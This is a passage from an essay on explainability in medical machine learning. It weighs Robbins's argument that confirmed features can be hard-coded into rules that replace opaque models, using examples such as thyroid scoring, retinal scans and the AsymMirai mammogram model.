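| More extensive vessels and a darker ring around the optic disc in men | Yes | Yes | Yes, at one hospital | No, and doctors have no need of it |
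| Cancer cells near fat (TAF) | Yes | Yes | Yes for overall survival, in 258 patients; less certain for deaths from the cancer | No |
| Cancer cells touching fat (SARIFA) | No, pathologists noticed it | Yes | Yes, in stored samples from thousands of patients | Needs studies that follow new patients |
| Brown spots and pinker skin around a mole | Yes | Yes | Not tested as signs of melanoma | No |
| New attributes in Google's images of eyes and chests | Yes | Some, by a panel | Left to later studies | No |
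| Whatever predicts knee pain on X-rays | Yes | No | The model's predictions were, but there is no feature to test | No |
| Lengths of DNA fragments in Alzheimer's disease | Yes, according to the companies | Yes | Needs independent tests | No |

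## Whether a confirmed feature can replace the model

The pathologists in Monza found widespread TAF with a microscope, without using the model that had suggested it. If larger studies confirm the sign, a hospital could add it to its pathologists' checklist and might no longer need to run the model. Robbins argues that once researchers have confirmed a new consideration, people can hard-code it and have no reason to let an opaque model make the decision.

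### The catch-22 argument

This view extends an argument about explanations that justify decisions. Robbins calls the argument a catch-22, after Joseph Heller's novel about an American bomber squadron. In the novel, an airman can stop flying missions if he is insane and asks to stop, but only a sane man would ask. Robbins thinks that anyone who wants machine learning to explain itself faces a similar catch:

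1. If a decision needs an explanation, people may leave it to a model only if someone can check the considerations the model used.
2. To check them, that person has to know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable can hard-code them.
4. Once they are in an explicit rule, nobody needs the model.

His main example is a bank that spends millions on a model that explains its loan decisions. The model refuses one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer sees at once that these are terrible reasons and overrules the model. It approves another applicant because her debts are low compared with her savings and her income is high compared with her rent, and the officer agrees. But an officer who can tell the good reasons from the bad ones already knows what a lender should consider.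 The bank could have written those considerations into an ordinary program that doesn't use height.

With a newly discovered feature, the problem arises after researchers have confirmed the feature. Doctors then know as much about the feature as the loan officer knows about debt and savings, and they can write it down too.

Robbins concludes that people should use machine learning only for decisions that need no explanation. If a bank's model blocks a credit card because a payment looks fraudulent, the customer can confirm that she made it, and nobody has to know why the model flagged the payment.

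### Which medical decisions need an explanation

The argument covers fewer medical decisions than it seems to. Robbins exempts a model that picks out moles for biopsy, so a clinic could keep using one even if it had a good rule. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that medical AI doesn't always have to be explainable, but that procedural fairness requires explainability when a model helps to allocate medical resources. A patient who doesn't get the last bed in intensive care can reasonably ask what counted against him. The catch-22 seems most convincing for decisions like this one, because a hospital committee could agree on the considerations, publish them and apply them without an opaque model.

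Some philosophers object that doctors often can't explain their decisions either, so it would be unfair to demand more of a model. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, replies that other people can often find doctors' reasons even when the doctors can't state them. Doctors absorb the norms of their profession during training, and anyone can study that training and the habits of the hospitals where they work. Adams doesn't think the same is possible for a model, because nothing reliably connects its internal workings to norms that people have thought about and agreed on.

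The contrast is less sharp than Adams suggests. He uses the example of a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. People explained this pattern by finding out how hospitals treated those patients, so the explanation came from the social setting, as it would have for a doctor. But they could only explain it because someone had noticed the pattern in a model that people could read.

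Adams defends explicability against critics who think the four older principles of medical ethics already cover it. He doesn't discuss the catch-22, and his defence doesn't resolve it. Even if models ought to be explicable, Robbins can still say that people could do without any model that meets this demand.

### Recognising a good reason without a list

A doctor may be able to recognise acceptable considerations without being able to list them all. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, makes this objection to the catch-22. People can easily tell whether a picture shows a cat, and whether someone else identified the cat on the right basis, but it is very hard to write rules that define what a cat looks like. A passenger can likewise tell that a driver braked for a good reason without being able to write a program that drives. Buijsman adds that people turned to machine learning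 because such rules were so hard to write.

Robbins could reply that the explanations would already put the considerations into words. If a doctor reads "lactate" on the screen and accepts it, somebody can add it to a list. After a thousand explanations, the hospital would have a list of everything its doctors had accepted. This is a good reply for named measurements like lactate, but a weaker one for recognizing cats, since someone who had approved "pointed ears", "whiskers" and "fur" a thousand times would have a list that fits a fox equally well.

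Doctors are also better at rejecting bad reasons than at listing good ones. Nobody had thought to forbid networks from using the letters that radiographers place on chest X-rays, but any radiologist would have rejected the letters as a sign of COVID-19 once she knew a network was using them. A hospital can't ban every irrelevant feature in advance, because it doesn't know what they will be. As Robbins would point out, a rule made only of good considerations excludes them automatically, but that rule still has to diagnose the disease well enough from those considerations alone. If it can't, the radiologist has used an explanation to catch a fault in a model that she couldn't have replaced with such a rule.

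In his 2025 paper, Robbins doubts that such checks catch enough. A model might use a combination of features that stands in for race, and nobody reading the explanation would realise it. But that doesn't show that the check was useless when a radiologist found the letters.

### From a list to a rule

OsloMet's *AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, a blog post that supports Robbins, gives an example of a rule a bank could use: "if debt-to-income ratio exceeds 2, reject loan, otherwise accept". The list of acceptable considerations contains the debt-to-income ratio but not the number 2. A second bank could accept the same consideration, set the limit at 4, and lend to many people whom the first bank refuses.

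Medical considerations need both cut-offs and weights, because a doctor has to know how much a lactate of 4 counts compared with a mean blood pressure of 62. They also interact. Lactate rises for a while after a major epileptic seizure, so a high level an hour after a seizure is much weaker evidence of sepsis than the same level in someone who hasn't had one. A rule that gives everyone ten points for high lactate will cause false alarms among patients with epilepsy. Someone could add an exception, but 20 considerations form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is more than any committee will discuss.

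Robbins can answer that people don't have to guess the numbers, because a statistician can estimate cut-offs and weights from patient records and put them into a formula that anyone can read. Robbins says in a note that he is writing about deep learning, so his argument allows a readable formula fitted to data. But this changes what hard-coding means. The bank's officers were supposed to be able to write the program from what they already knew, and now they need a computer to learn part of it from thousands of cases.

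A score for lumps in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, shows how much this can matter. Such lumps are common and most are harmless. Radiologists in many hospitals decide which ones need a biopsy using TI-RADS, a points system from the American College of Radiology. They score each lump on five features seen on an ultrasound scan: what it is made of, how bright it looks, its shape, its edge, and any bright specks inside it. For example, a solid lump gets two points, and one that is taller than wide gets three. Under this system, a lump with seven or more points should have a biopsy if it measures at least a centimetre.

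In 2019 Benjamin Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues reported in *Radiology* that they had revised the points with machine learning. They had an expert's descriptions of 1,325 lumps and knew from biopsies which were cancer. Their program tried many sets of points, kept those that best separated the cancers from the harmless lumps, and combined and varied them to make new sets to try. It changed the points for eight features. Six features received no points, which made the score quicker to use.

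The team then compared the two scores on another 100 lumps, of which 85 were harmless. With the expert's descriptions, the original score correctly classified 40 of the 85 as harmless and the revised score 55. Eight radiologists with less expertise also did better with the revised score, correctly classifying an average of 55% of the harmless lumps instead of 48%. The team reported that the revised score was about as good as the original at finding cancers. But the test included only 15 cancers, so missing one more would have lowered the detection rate by almost seven percentage points. A hospital would want results from many more cancers before relying on that result.

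The experts who designed the original score already knew every consideration on the list, so according to the catch-22, they had no use for machine learning. Yet their points would have sent 15 more people with harmless lumps for a biopsy, out of 85, than the points the program found. Knowing the acceptable considerations therefore wasn't enough to write the best rule. The revised score, however, is a short table that a radiologist can use by hand. Machine learning helped to make the rule but isn't needed to apply it, which is close to what Robbins wants for newly confirmed features.

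### Who measures the feature

The expert correctly classified 65% of the harmless lumps and the other radiologists 55%. They all used the same revised points, so the difference must have come from how they described the lumps. Even if a rule gives two points for an irregular edge, someone has to judge whether the edge is irregular.

People can identify many confirmed features without the model. Pathologists could recognise TAF, and a nurse can compare an iris with a colour chart. Some of the differences between men's and women's retinas are harder to identify. Men tend to have slightly more points where vessels fork or end, but ophthalmologists won't count them during an appointment. A rule based on that number would need software to trace the vessels, and the best software for this may well be another opaque network.

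Robbins has a good answer here, because a person can check a measurement. The count of forks is what his 2025 paper calls a verifiable output. An ophthalmologist can count the forks in a few dozen photographs, compare her results with the software's, and trust the software if they agree, without knowing how it finds a vessel. The hospital could then let an opaque network do the measuring and use an explicit rule to make the decision.

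Researchers at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built something similar for detailed scans of the retina, which Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. One network turns the scan into a map of the tissues, showing for example where fluid has collected. A second network uses only the map to recommend how urgently the patient needs a specialist. This second step is also a neural network rather than an explicit rule, but a doctor can compare the map with the scan before considering the recommendation.

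The separation also made the system easier to repair. When the team tried it on scans from a different type of machine, 46.6% of its recommendations were wrong. They retrained only the network that draws the maps, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. The second network could stay the same because fluid in the retina means the same thing whichever machine took the scan.

A hospital that hard-codes its decisions in this way still uses an opaque model for a smaller job that people can check. That seems a real improvement, but the hospital's continued use of the model contradicts the idea that confirming a feature makes the technology unnecessary.

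### Patterns that nobody can put into words

Robbins argues in a later paper that models detect patterns nobody can put into words, which is a deeper problem for the claim that people can hard-code confirmed features. One early success of machine learning was reading handwritten numbers. People write a 7 with or without a bar, upright or slanting, with a straight or curved stem, and nobody could turn all this into rules for a program. He says the same of pictures of cats. A network doesn't just look for a tail and whiskers, and it works so well because it isn't limited by how people pick out features.

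If this is true of every pattern a model learns, nobody could hard-code any of them, and a doctor couldn't check them. But the 2019 paper's argument depends on both being possible, since the loan officer reads the model's reasons and the bank writes the good ones into a program.

One way to reconcile the two papers is to read them as a dilemma. If an explanation consists of considerations that people can understand, they can write a rule from it, and if it doesn't, they can't use it to check anything. Either way, explaining the opaque model doesn't make it acceptable for decisions that need an explanation. This argument is stronger than the one either paper makes alone, and it fits the later paper's closing advice to avoid black-box models whenever people must be able to interpret them.

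The dilemma leaves out explanations that put only part of a pattern into words. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of judges, for example, people could name grooming and heavy faces, but these left most of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained. A rule could include the named part, but the rest would stay in the network and might be just as useful for prediction.

A researcher can therefore make a discovery even if Robbins is right that nobody can articulate what a model detects. She only has to find a feature that she can describe, that tends to occur when the model's score is high, and that predicts the disease in new patients. Robbins allows for this when he says that a hypothesis generator needn't match the model perfectly. Doctors can then hard-code the feature she confirmed. But if the feature only roughly matches what the model detects, a rule based on it may predict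 less well than the model, so we can't assume that it can replace the model.

Some findings can't yet be hard-coded. Pierson's network predicts pain from something in knee X-rays that nobody has identified, so nobody can write a rule for it.

### Left-right differences in mammograms

Breast cancer screening provides a test of how much of an opaque model one named feature can replace. Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms (X-rays of each breast from two angles). Its developers at MIT had tested it on patients from seven hospitals in several countries, so there was good reason to think its scores reflected real differences in risk. But Mirai doesn't show what a high score is based on.

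In 2024 Jon Donnelly, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues reported in *Radiology* that differences between the left and right breasts might explain much of it. Radiologists already look for such differences, because a patch of dense tissue on one side with nothing like it on the other can be a sign of cancer. The team tested the idea by building a simpler model called AsymMirai. It keeps the part of Mirai that turns each X-ray into a grid of internal numbers, but replaces the complicated network that follows. It lines up the two breasts, subtracts one grid from the other and bases the risk on where they differ most. The radiologist can see which tissue that is.

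The researchers compared the two models on more than 210,000 screening mammograms from some 82,000 patients at Emory University's hospitals in Georgia. AsymMirai scored 0.79 and Mirai 0.84 at predicting cancer within one year, and they scored 0.66 and 0.71 at predicting it within five years. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

The correlation between the two models' risk scores was about 0.7, so each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. This fits the team's conclusion that left-right differences are a key part of what Mirai uses, but other features could also contribute substantially. The correlation also can't show that Mirai uses the differences at all, since Mirai might use another feature that usually occurs with them. Changing the tissue in one breast of an image and rerunning Mirai would be a more direct test.

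AsymMirai did best in 183 patients for whom it had highlighted the same tissue year after year, scoring 0.92 for cancer within three years. The group is a tiny part of the study, and the researchers selected it by how the model behaved, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do for an ordinary patient. Still, a radiologist might reasonably look more closely at tissue the model keeps highlighting.

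AsymMirai hard-codes only the final step of measuring the feature, which is the subtraction. "Difference between the breasts" is easy to understand, and a radiologist would accept it as a consideration. But AsymMirai subtracts Mirai's internal numbers, not the brightness of the X-rays, and nobody has a description of what each of those numbers stands for. A radiologist who looks for asymmetry with her own eyes is measuring something related, perhaps only loosely.

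The next table compares AsymMirai with two of the earlier cases. It shows how well the whole opaque model performed and how well the named feature performed by itself.

| Prediction | Opaque model | Named feature | Who or what measured the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 | Part of the opaque model |
| Breast cancer within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 | Part of the opaque model |
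| Death from colon cancer, earlier patients | 0.698 | 0.661 | Software |
| Death from colon cancer, more recent patients | 0.686 | 0.682 | Software |
| Sex, from a photograph of the retina | 0.97 | 0.66 | Ophthalmologists after brief training |

The last row compares results on different photographs, so it is only a rough guide. Even so, how closely the features matched the models varied widely. For the more recent colon cancer patients, one feature performed almost as well as the model, while the features people learned to see in the retina provided only about a third of the network's advantage over guessing.

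### Whether simple models lose accuracy

Rudin thinks people give up on simple models too easily. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, complicated models often do no better than simple ones once someone has prepared the data well. A model that people can read also helps them find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes may raise the model's accuracy.

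She also gives a more general reason to expect a good simple model. For many problems, a large number of models predict about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but all the good models for a particular problem might be complicated.

Some examples from medicine support Rudin's view. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records scored 0.858 at predicting deaths, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. Rudin also worked with Aaron Struck and other neurologists on a score for hospital patients who might have seizures. The doctor looks for six features, five in the recording of the patient's brain waves and one in the patient's history. One feature is worth two points and the others are worth one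 each. The estimated risk of a seizure is about 5% with no points, 12% with one, 27% with two and 50% with three. As with the thyroid score, a computer chose the points from patient data, and doctors can add them up in their heads.

Both successes start from features that people had already measured or described. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is sympathetic to Rudin but doubts that this approach carries over to raw images. Almost all the famous results in image-based diagnosis came from deep networks, and he thinks a regression formula or a decision tree is unlikely to match a deep network that performs extremely well. He calls the interpretability of such simple models "strong". He has more hope for "moderate" interpretability, which comes from combining a deep network with parts that people can follow. AsymMirai is a good example.

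One of Grote's examples is BagNet, a network that looks at small patches of a picture separately and then adds up the evidence from each. It came close to the best networks of its time at naming the objects in ordinary photographs. Its heat maps are faithful because they show exactly how much each patch contributed to the total, but a person still has to work out what the network detected inside a patch.

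Grote's main medical example is a model by Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues that judges whether a lump on a mammogram is cancerous. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images. The model compares each new lump with typical examples it has learned, and the doctor can see which ones the lump resembles. The model scored about 0.84 on this task, and radiologists scored 0.91. Grote points out that this gap doesn't show how much interpretability lowered the model's score, since a network that didn't have to be interpretable might have done no better on those images.

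A model like Barnett's also depends on what radiologists already know about the edges of lumps, and Grote wonders how well the method would work where medical knowledge is less advanced. The method would be a poor way to find an unknown sign. But once other researchers had confirmed a new sign, developers could mark it on training images and build it into such a model. Grote distinguishes between using machine learning to discover something and using it in the clinic. A large, complicated model may be necessary at first, and people may be able to simplify it once they learn what matters. This is a more cautious version of Robbins's claim about hard-coding.

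Simplifying a model doesn't always make it readable. Grote mentions distillation, in which a small neural network learns to imitate the predictions of several large ones. The small network takes less computing power to run, but it is still hard to read. A decision tree with hundreds of branches is explicit but too large for anyone to take in. Grote also cites research in which people had trouble spotting errors even in simple models because they were given too much information. So writing a consideration into a rule doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when the rule goes wrong.

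An opaque model that scores higher on one set of images may not do so on another. Grote cites a review which found that leading medical imaging models performed much less consistently when tested on a different set of images. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers at the hospital that developed it but only 70 at a hospital with different cameras, while a simple rule finds 84 at both. If the two hospitals had equal numbers of patients, a health service would find 80 of every 100 cancers with the model and 84 with the rule. Grote would choose the rule, because he prefers stable performance to performance that is usually brilliant and sometimes terrible. The service could do better still by testing both at each hospital, then using the model at the first and the rule at the second, which would find 87.

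Robbins accepts that machine learning is often more powerful than explicit rules, and his argument doesn't depend on the two being equally accurate. He thinks people shouldn't use an opaque model for a decision that needs an explanation, even if the model is better. But if a rule finds fewer cancers than the model, it would be wrong to conclude that "nobody needs the model", because the model could have helped the patients whose cancers the rule misses. He should say instead that the model is unacceptable for that decision, but that depends on whether the decision needs an explanation. He thinks selecting patients for a biopsy doesn't need one, so by his own standards a hospital could keep the better model after someone had written the rule.

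### Choosing between the rule and the model

A rule based on the feature can replace the model when people can measure the feature reliably without the model and the model adds no useful information beyond it. The revised thyroid score may nearly meet these conditions, and TAF could too if pathologists elsewhere can grade it as consistently as the two in Monza. A hospital then benefits from dropping the model, because the rule costs almost nothing to use and works in clinics without digital scanners, and doctors can see when it doesn't suit a patient.

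If only software can measure the feature, the hospital needs a model to measure it but can still use an explicit rule to make the decision. This arrangement is better when people can check the measurement. They can count the forks in a blood vessel, but they can't check AsymMirai's internal differences in the same way, so AsymMirai needs thorough validation as a whole.

The model may also remain the better predictor after everyone has agreed on the rule. Researchers can find out by turning round the question they ask about a new sign. They already know what the feature adds to existing tests, and now they have to measure what the model adds to the feature. Suppose that 800 patients don't have the feature, and 26 of them turn out to have the disease. These figures are invented:

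| Patients without the feature | If the model still adds something | If the model adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| High score from the model | 12 of 100 ill (12%) | 3 of 100 ill (3%) |
| Low score from the model | 14 of 700 ill (2%) | 23 of 700 ill (3%) |

In the first case, the model identifies a small group with six times the risk of the others, although the rule treats all 800 patients alike. Without the model, the hospital would no longer identify those 12 people. In the second case, the model's score makes no difference once the doctor knows about the feature, so the hospital can switch the model off. The team should make the same comparison among patients who do have the feature. It should also repeat the comparison in other hospitals, because the model's extra information might come from a shortcut.

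If the first result holds up, those 100 patients are also the best group in which to look for the next feature. The model scores them as high-risk for a reason the confirmed sign doesn't cover, so researchers could apply the explanation methods again to this group alone. Each feature they confirm and add to the rule reduces what the model can add to it. At some point, the model may still predict better than the rule without anyone knowing what it is detecting.
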